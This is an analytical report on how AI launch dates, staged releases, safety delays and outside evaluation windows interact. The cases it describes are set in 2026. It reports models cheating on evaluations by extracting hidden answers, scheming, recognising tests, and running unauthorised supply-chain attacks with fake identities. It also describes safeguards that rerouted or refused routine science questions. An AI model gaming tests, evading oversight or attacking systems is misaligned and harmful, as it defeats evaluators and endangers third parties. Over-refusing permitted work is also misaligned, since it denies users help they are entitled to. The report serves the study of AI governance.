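Restrictions on a public model can also block legitimate uses. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 sent even routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines to the weaker Opus 4.8. This rerouting also kept independent testers from fully evaluating Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

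### Leaks and open weights

An early-access group has to be small enough to be secure but large enough to include the people who need the model. *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that several members of a private online forum gained access without permission on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One was a contractor for Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The forum members reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later.

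David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". A rough calculation supports him. If each person has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 2,000 people and 55% with 8,000. Lindner also said China must already have the model, but a leak to an online forum is weak evidence for that.

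Anthropic hosted Mythos Preview, so it could cut off intruders once it found them, but a leak of a model's weights is permanent. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage, so the company couldn't use what it might have learned from the rest of that stage.

A developer can stage an open-weight release by model size, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. After publishing the smallest version, OpenAI could still hold back the larger ones, though it could not recall the small one. A developer with only one model can start by offering hosted access, but publishing the weights has to be the last stage.

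### When a partial release keeps the promise

A partial release keeps the developer's promise to users who can, by the promised date, do most of what the developer said they could. It can therefore break the promise to some customers while keeping it to others. A novelist who wanted Fable 5 for editing got the model Anthropic had advertised, but someone who had been counting on it to test a bank's defences would have got the older Opus 4.8 for much of that work. Astra's standard restrictions on hacking created a similar difference between users.

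Anthropic did not break a promise by limiting access to Mythos Preview, because it had said from the start that it did not plan to release that model generally. It had only set a goal of eventually offering similar models to everyone. If it had told the public to expect Mythos Preview on 7 April, giving access to 50 organisations would have kept the promise only to those organisations.

People left out of an early stage also need to know the conditions for starting the next one. If the developer sets none, people can't tell a staged release from a cancellation. New terms can also exclude customers. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they used Fable 5. A company whose privacy rules forbade that could not use the model, even though Anthropic had technically released it to everyone.

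### Fable 5's hidden limits

Fable 5 notified users when it passed a question about hacking or biology to Opus 4.8. For some requests about advanced AI development, such as building systems to train large models, Anthropic had instead deliberately made Fable 5's answers less useful without notifying users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traced the policy to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card.

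Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but users could not tell which requests were affected. A researcher who got a poor answer might abandon a good idea, or pay for more attempts, without realising that Anthropic had weakened the model's help on purpose. Anyone working on AI also had reason to doubt answers that Anthropic had not weakened.

The backlash began within hours of the launch on 9 June. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic's reasons made that suspicion harder to dismiss. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said it wanted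 to protect America's lead over foreign adversaries, but also that its terms forbade customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems.

Anthropic apologised on 10 June, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It promised to show users each time a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 and to give software developers a reason for any refusal. The government's order took Fable 5 offline two days later.

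Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the limits. It wrote on X that invisible safeguards could be narrower and had let it release the model sooner, according to TokenFeed's *Anthropic's invisible hand gets caught in the cookie jar*. Users who can see a block can reword their requests until one gets through, so a visible safeguard may have to be broader. Anthropic warned that more harmless requests might be blocked as it refined the new version. Customers may find that more annoying, but they can see what is blocked and use another model for that work.

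## How do announced dates and delays affect competitors?

A launch date can lead a rival to abandon a similar model, or push it to skip tests so it can launch first. A safety delay can ease that pressure or give the rival a chance to get ahead. Economic theory helps predict each reaction, but direct evidence from AI is scarce. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, but a race began about three months later. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own models.

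### How an early announcement changes a market

A preannouncement is a public statement about a product before it is available. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied products that become more useful as more people adopt them. People who can't wait buy the old product, and each purchase makes it more attractive to the next buyer, so a better product may arrive too late to succeed. If the preannouncement comes early enough, some buyers wait, and the new product can succeed. Farrell and Saloner found that this can leave people worse off overall, because buyers who wait don't consider those left with the abandoned product.

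Customers of hosted AI models can often switch with little work, so a rival's announced release date is probably less likely to make them delay a purchase. But a hospital group about to sign a two-year contract with one developer might hold off if another promises a better model in June. If the second developer then postpones the model until September, the hospitals have waited three extra months, and the first developer may have lost a sale to a product that wasn't available.

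Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao examined late software in *Truth or Consequences* (2001) and concluded that some companies had deliberately announced products too early in order to discourage others from entering the market. The tactic works only if competitors believe the announcement, so a developer that has missed several dates is less able to use it. The public has no reason to regret this effect of the developer's lost credibility.

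An announcement is more likely to hurry a rival that has almost finished its own model. A company a year behind may decide to build something else, while a company two weeks behind could still launch first by cutting its tests short. Such rushing is a serious concern because the leading AI developers often release comparable models within weeks or months of each other.

### A mathematical model of a race

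*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the care that AI developers take. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins.

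The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its care by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at:

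s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full care. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would take full care, but five would choose s = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. More competitors make carelessness more tempting because a team that expects to win only one race in five suffers the consequences of its own carelessness only that often.

If every team knows every other team's ability, the best team can take only as much care as its lead allows and still win. Its level of care is its lead divided by e, the hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. At full hostility (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a care level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

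The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less hostility between teams reduces the risk in every case, and the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's ability, including their own. The other patterns have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own ability, because weak teams cut the most corners and are less likely to win in a larger field. If the importance of ability relative to risk-taking (μ) is 5 and hostility (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Knowing rivals' ability can also reduce the risk when hostility is low and taking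 risks matters much more than ability. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% if they know only their own ability and 67% if they know each other's.

Product launches differ from this race. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models and release new ones every few months, so a developer that launches three weeks late still has customers. A careless developer can also face lawsuits or lose staff even if it doesn't cause a complete disaster. These differences make cutting corners less attractive than in the model. But a real developer may bear only a small part of the harm it causes, which makes cutting corners more attractive. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what increases the danger than for estimating how large the danger is.

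### What a launch date tells a rival

A published date gives rivals an idea of how far along a developer is. Suppose two developers each believe the other is months from launching, and both plan six more weeks of safety tests. One then announces that it will launch in four weeks. The other knows that finishing its tests would make it second, so it may cut them to three weeks. If the first developer had announced a launch for the next day, the second could not have launched first by hurrying and might as well have finished testing. A date is probably most harmful when it reveals a close race that the rival can still win.

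A developer that announces a safety delay gives its rivals information about both its schedule and its model. When OpenAI slowed Astra, its rivals learned that they might have more time before the launch and that OpenAI might have a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The extra time let them test carefully with less risk of falling behind, but the news about Astra's abilities gave them a reason to catch up. People outside the companies can't easily tell which mattered more.

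Setting a firm date only after the main safety tests also gives rivals less time to react. But Armstrong and colleagues note that too much secrecy may prevent teams from building trust, which they need to reach agreements and which could reduce the hostility that makes them take risks.

### What happened after Anthropic withheld Claude

In summer 2022, Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, had just finished training the first version of Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and set off an enormous wave of investment. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei later said the company had worried that an earlier launch would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV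 reported.

Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It also earned the company credibility with many people in AI safety, who saw it as evidence that Anthropic would put safety ahead of money. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, but that "it's not totally clear-cut."

Anthropic had not publicly promised to release Claude, so holding it back broke no commitment. Its experience still shows that one developer cannot prevent a race by waiting if another is ready to launch. Waiting may have delayed the race by three months, but nobody can measure how much safer that delay made anyone.

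### What forecasters told OpenAI about GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect measurable signs that the AI race was speeding up. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, they predicted that the race would slow if OpenAI waited another six months, or if it announced GPT-4 more quietly than it had announced GPT-3.

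OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it was worried about acceleration. It did not wait the additional six months, so there is no way to check the forecasters' prediction. Even if the prediction was correct, that would not show whether the benefit would have justified the wait.

OpenAI also cautioned that publicizing a model quietly has a limited effect when it offers new abilities that people can easily try. This is plausible, because users can spread the news themselves. A developer that wants to avoid provoking rivals may achieve more by changing the launch date than by toning down the announcement.

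The timing of two companies' announcements can mislead people about whether one influenced the other. On 11 July 2025, the day Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. Gizmodo (2025) described online speculation that OpenAI had delayed for fear of being outshone, but found no confirmation. Moonshot must have built its model before it knew about the delay, so the same-day launch isn't evidence that the delay encouraged a competitor either.

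OpenAI's delay of its open model mattered for competition. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, presented it as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese developers of open models. People who wanted a capable open model that July could download a Chinese one while they waited.

### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it lacked them. It dropped that implied promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability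 to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in the post announcing the new version. It said its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of protection against theft of a model's weights as "currently not possible".

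The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed it to do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts with less demanding ones and promises more only under certain conditions:

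| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
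| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it only if it could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. The table also leaves out close races in which at least one rival is careless. The pressure to cut corners is greatest in those races, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in them.

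Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it probably wouldn't pause than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also welcomed its new commitment to publish regular risk reports. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They added that a real pause could have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and could have prompted others to act.

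Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a long pause in development than against a short delay to a release. A developer that postpones a launch by four weeks can use the time for safety research and may be able to keep training its next model. A developer with a three-month lead would lose less than a third of it. The argument also assumes that the developer staying in the race is more responsible than its rivals, and every developer can believe that about itself.

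### What rivals did when OpenAI slowed Astra

Less than six months after Anthropic's revision, OpenAI slowed Astra without waiting for its competitors. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. On 14 August 2026, a week after OpenAI's warning, Anthropic said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause. Both companies were expected to go public, so investors might soon compare their release schedules.

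Anthropic may have been right that its models didn't need a pause. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, but Anthropic said this happened because staff had accidentally given them internet access. Its decision to continue is therefore only weak evidence that it was exploiting OpenAI's delay.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its warning, and Mowshowitz later listed competition from Astra among the possible reasons for Anthropic's disappointing third-quarter revenue. The delay evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from competing. A short delay to one model doesn't show what would happen if a developer paused for a year, but it is evidence against the idea that any unilateral delay is commercially ruinous.

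Slowing down may have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several senior people who had worked on safety had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without the pause. Losing its best researchers could set a developer back further than launching a month late.

Others thought the delay too limited to change the industry's course. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, said keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause." He wanted governments to stop companies from building superhuman autonomous systems. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety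 standards.

### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI's competition clause lets it lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's model exists and lacks comparable safeguards, so a launch date alone would not trigger the clause. OpenAI must also share information to support its claim that its own protections remain stronger.

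OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but they could still be weak. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a careless rival's score 40. OpenAI could lower its score to 41 and still be more protective. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the most careless company. The only condition preventing this is that OpenAI must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI assesses that itself.

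Rivals can also influence a release even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other developers' models already create. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's release affected this judgement. In its published justification for releasing Astra, however, OpenAI relied on the model's own safeguards.

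### Could developers agree to pause together?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to a well-known problem in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. These invented payoffs for one developer illustrate the problem:

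| | Rival slows down | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Developer goes ahead | 4 | 1 |

The developer gains a point by going ahead, whatever the rival does. If both reason this way, they get 1 each instead of 3. Even a believable promise from the rival to slow down wouldn't help, because the developer would then get 4 by going ahead and only 3 by slowing down too.

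But a developer may not want to go ahead alone if it thinks doing so could cause a disaster. Suppose that going ahead while the rival slows is worth only 2. The developer should now slow down whenever it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. In this version, reliable information about the rival can solve the problem. Anthropic's promise to match the safeguards of careful competitors makes sense if Anthropic is in this situation.

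Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to organise such a slowdown in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). As Chen summarises it, developers or outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, restricts access to similar models, and delays related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when the work meets agreed safety standards.

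OpenAI carried out part of this plan by testing Astra, pausing some work and warning the public. The missing part was an obligation on anyone else to pause. Alaga and Schuett discuss several ways to create one, including public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement.

*Response to “Coordinated pausing”* finds the case for a coordinated pausing scheme solid but says important questions about its feasibility remain open. It notes that developers might refuse to join for fear of falling behind. The scheme could also tempt a developer to hide a dangerous result, since reporting it would stop its own work. A developer whose model is already delayed might exaggerate a danger so that its rivals have to wait too. An independent evaluator would make both harder.

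### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competitors to hold back products could break American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can't easily defend such an agreement by arguing that competition is unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

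In 2016 the European Commission also fined several truck makers about €2.9 billion in total for a cartel that had fixed prices and coordinated when to introduce emissions-reducing technology. An agreement among AI developers to pause briefly over a demonstrated danger would be easier to defend, because its purpose would be to protect the public. But developers could not be sure of winning such a case, so they might avoid even a useful agreement.

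The legal risk is lower if each developer decides independently after reading a rival's public warning, or if a government requires them all to pause. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, even if the result would limit competition.

### Joint steps in 2026

Developers and their employees mostly took that last route in 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a mechanism to allow a globally coordinated pause, according to Axios. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

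Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives. Axios reported that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development. The signatories ask for tools that would make a slowdown possible if one became necessary, but the letter does not commit any company to slowing down.

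The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra. The statement and the slowdown are consistent if a company can delay for a few weeks by itself but needs others to join a longer pause.

While Astra was still on hold, OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together on defence. On 27 August they joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Companies can agree on defensive work more easily than on a pause, because none of them has to let competitors get ahead.

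Even a firm agreement among American developers would leave out their Chinese competitors, whose open-weight models are catching up. An American company might accept a four-week pause that left out those competitors but refuse a year-long one, which is why the letter calls for an international effort.

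## How do launch dates affect outside evaluators?

A launch date also sets a deadline for outside evaluators, the government institutes, research groups and companies that test a model independently of its developer. OpenAI gave the nonprofit SecureBio 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before launching it in November 2026, which was long enough for SecureBio to find a weakness and for OpenAI to fix it. In February 2025, METR had only a week with GPT-4.5 and could not rule out large-scale risks.

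### What evaluators need before a launch

Evaluators need a nearly final model and enough access and time to test it. The developer then needs time to act on what they find. *SecureBio's GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for each step.

SecureBio checked whether the model could help someone misuse biology. In one test, the model had to find ways past the checks DNA suppliers run to catch orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and also uses separate classifiers to block them. With the classifiers off, the first version SecureBio tested refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

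| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio got access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | SecureBio received updated versions to test |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI launched the model |

After the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in this test even without the classifiers. Versions with full safeguards had already blocked the requests, so the fix mattered mainly if someone got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted user.

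Finding the problem, supplying a new version and retesting took 18 days. If SecureBio had first received the model on 10 November and everyone had worked at the same pace, its final report would have arrived 11 days after the launch. OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or go ahead with a fix that SecureBio had not finished checking.

What evaluators can learn also depends on which versions of the model they can test. SecureBio tested one version without any biological safeguards, to measure what the model could do, and others with full safeguards, to see what users would get. An evaluator with only the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, and testing only the unprotected version doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

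### Why a few days are rarely enough

Tests of capable models can take a long time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra's median time to break in was 42.6 hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Only two runs of that length would fit back to back in four days. Evaluators can run many copies at once, but they may have to restart them all if they find a mistake in the setup.

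They also have to read what the model did. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
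|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. In November 2025, it had similarly judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was in line with the trend. This shortcut is sensible when time is short, but it is least reliable for models that depart from the trend, which are the ones that most need outside testing.

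Short tests are also much better at showing danger than safety. A single successful attack proves that a model can carry one out. If a model fails all 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and it might do better with more time or better tools. A rushed evaluation can therefore justify delaying a release but not going ahead with it.

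Hurrying can make the tests themselves dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack, and in October it described security changes to its testing systems. An evaluator that receives a powerful model a week before launch has to set up both the tests and a secure place to run the model.

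### When the model changes after the test

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. AISI found that one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts against a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, so someone relying on the older results would have underestimated the newer version.

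A late change can also make a model safer than the tests suggest. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included a warning from Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive people. Apollo had found so much scheming in an early version that it advised against deploying that version at all. Anthropic said it had since fixed a fault in the version Apollo tested. If so, the warning no longer fully applied to the model Anthropic launched, but only another test could show how much had changed.

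After a small correction, a developer could rerun only a short set of the most important tests and compare the results with the earlier ones. If they differ noticeably, the evaluators need more time.

### The record of shortened testing

The best-known early case concerns OpenAI's own testers. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*) that the company had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week before the model's May launch. Staff said OpenAI had sent launch party invitations before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the safety testing team said the week had been long enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

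Both accounts may be true, because a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result. The party invitations suggest that OpenAI expected the tests to find no reason to delay the launch, but they are weaker evidence than they sound, since companies often plan events that they can cancel.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given outside testers, as well as staff, just days for their evaluations. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

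The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the change, because by 2025 OpenAI was releasing models more often and some differed less from their predecessors. The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on earlier versions instead of the final model. OpenAI told the newspaper that those versions were essentially the same as the ones it launched. When Obsolete, a publication that covers AI, asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, but that didn't answer the complaint about how many days testers got.

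Evaluators' own reports give a less complete picture, because some don't state how long they had.

| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time before launch | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | METR tested an earlier version and could not rule out all large-scale risks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than two weeks | The model often recognised that it was in a test, so Apollo gave no formal assessment |
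| GPT-5.6 Sol, previewed June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Cheating made the main measurement unreliable |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | The knowledge scores leave out refused questions, so they don't show how much help the public could get |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI | Tests ran for four days and ended four days before launch | Safeguards were off, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access |

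METR's report on GPT-4.5, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, says that tests before a public release can't address the risks from the developer's earlier internal use of the model. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes Apollo's work. The AISI row covers only the Zero Energy tests, and the institute may have had the model for longer.

These cases don't show a steady decline. SecureBio had three weeks in 2026, much better than METR's one week in 2025, but the two evaluators were assessing different risks. Developers could settle the question by publishing, for every launch, the dates each evaluator received the model and delivered its results.

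Even generous testing can miss flaws. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's heavily tested safeguards within days of its launch. METR also notes that it can't use brief outside tests to check whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to an official standard for how much time evaluators should get. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

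Under the code, developers should give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, depending on how serious the risk is and how new the method is. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most of the risks and methods it covers. Because this is an example and not a fixed minimum, a developer that allows less time can still argue that it was enough.

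SecureBio had 15 business days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. The code's example allows 20, including time to design tests, but SecureBio had already designed most of its tests for earlier models. A team building a new test would need far longer. AISI, for example, spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a little over four months after the wide launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, so evaluators have to start building new tests before developers announce the models they will be used on.

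The code calls for whatever access the evaluation requires, which can include a model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip them if its model is at least as safe as a suitable existing one, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

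The code does not set a minimum number of days between the evaluators' report and the launch, so a developer could allow a full 20 days of testing and still receive the results the evening before launch.

### What the UK institute showed after Astra's launch

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. In earlier tests, the institute had planted a weak route into the network. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find their own.

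| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. The models also formed hypotheses and built their own tools, original security research that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

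Because of the setup error, the models started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network but no passwords. The test is therefore better evidence of how well they move through a network than of how well they get into one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that with no security team watching, AISI couldn't measure whether the models would avoid detection.

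These results came 89 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, too late to affect the decision to release it. They mattered less than they might have because OpenAI had already rated the model Critical. If OpenAI had rated it only High, AISI would have shown that the public had spent three months using a model more dangerous than anyone had acknowledged.

AISI tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra and published its findings two weeks after the launch. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity work. AISI had switched the safeguards off, so its results confirm that the model needed strong protection but don't show whether OpenAI's protection was strong enough, which someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know.

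Outside tests can also reveal behaviour that a developer's own tests miss. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face accident, GPT-6 Astra never attacked surrounding systems. On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI reported that in some of its simulations the model had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software other people rely on. Constantin (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, and reports that the model created fake identities to help it. The two tests presented different situations, so the results don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's result was clearly a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

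The finding was already partly known by late September. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the launch, noted that AISI had seen simulated supply-chain attacks in a minority of cases, even when AISI had spelled out the limits of the task. OpenAI therefore had some evidence of this behaviour when it released Astra. It could point to its monitoring and to the model's improvement on other tests, but the release shows that giving evaluators time doesn't guarantee that their results will change a decision.

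### How a deadline can help evaluators

A fixed launch date has advantages for evaluators. To meet it, the developer must eventually stop changing the model and hand it over. Evaluators can reserve staff and computers for a particular fortnight, and they have to decide which tests matter most instead of refining them indefinitely.

An open-ended delay leaves outside evaluators without a date to plan around. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, it said it would recommend security controls for outside testers' riskier work, but it gave no launch date. An evaluator then doesn't know whether to run a quick test now or prepare a thorough one for later. If the evaluator finishes testing and the developer then trains the model for another two months, much of the work may be out of date.

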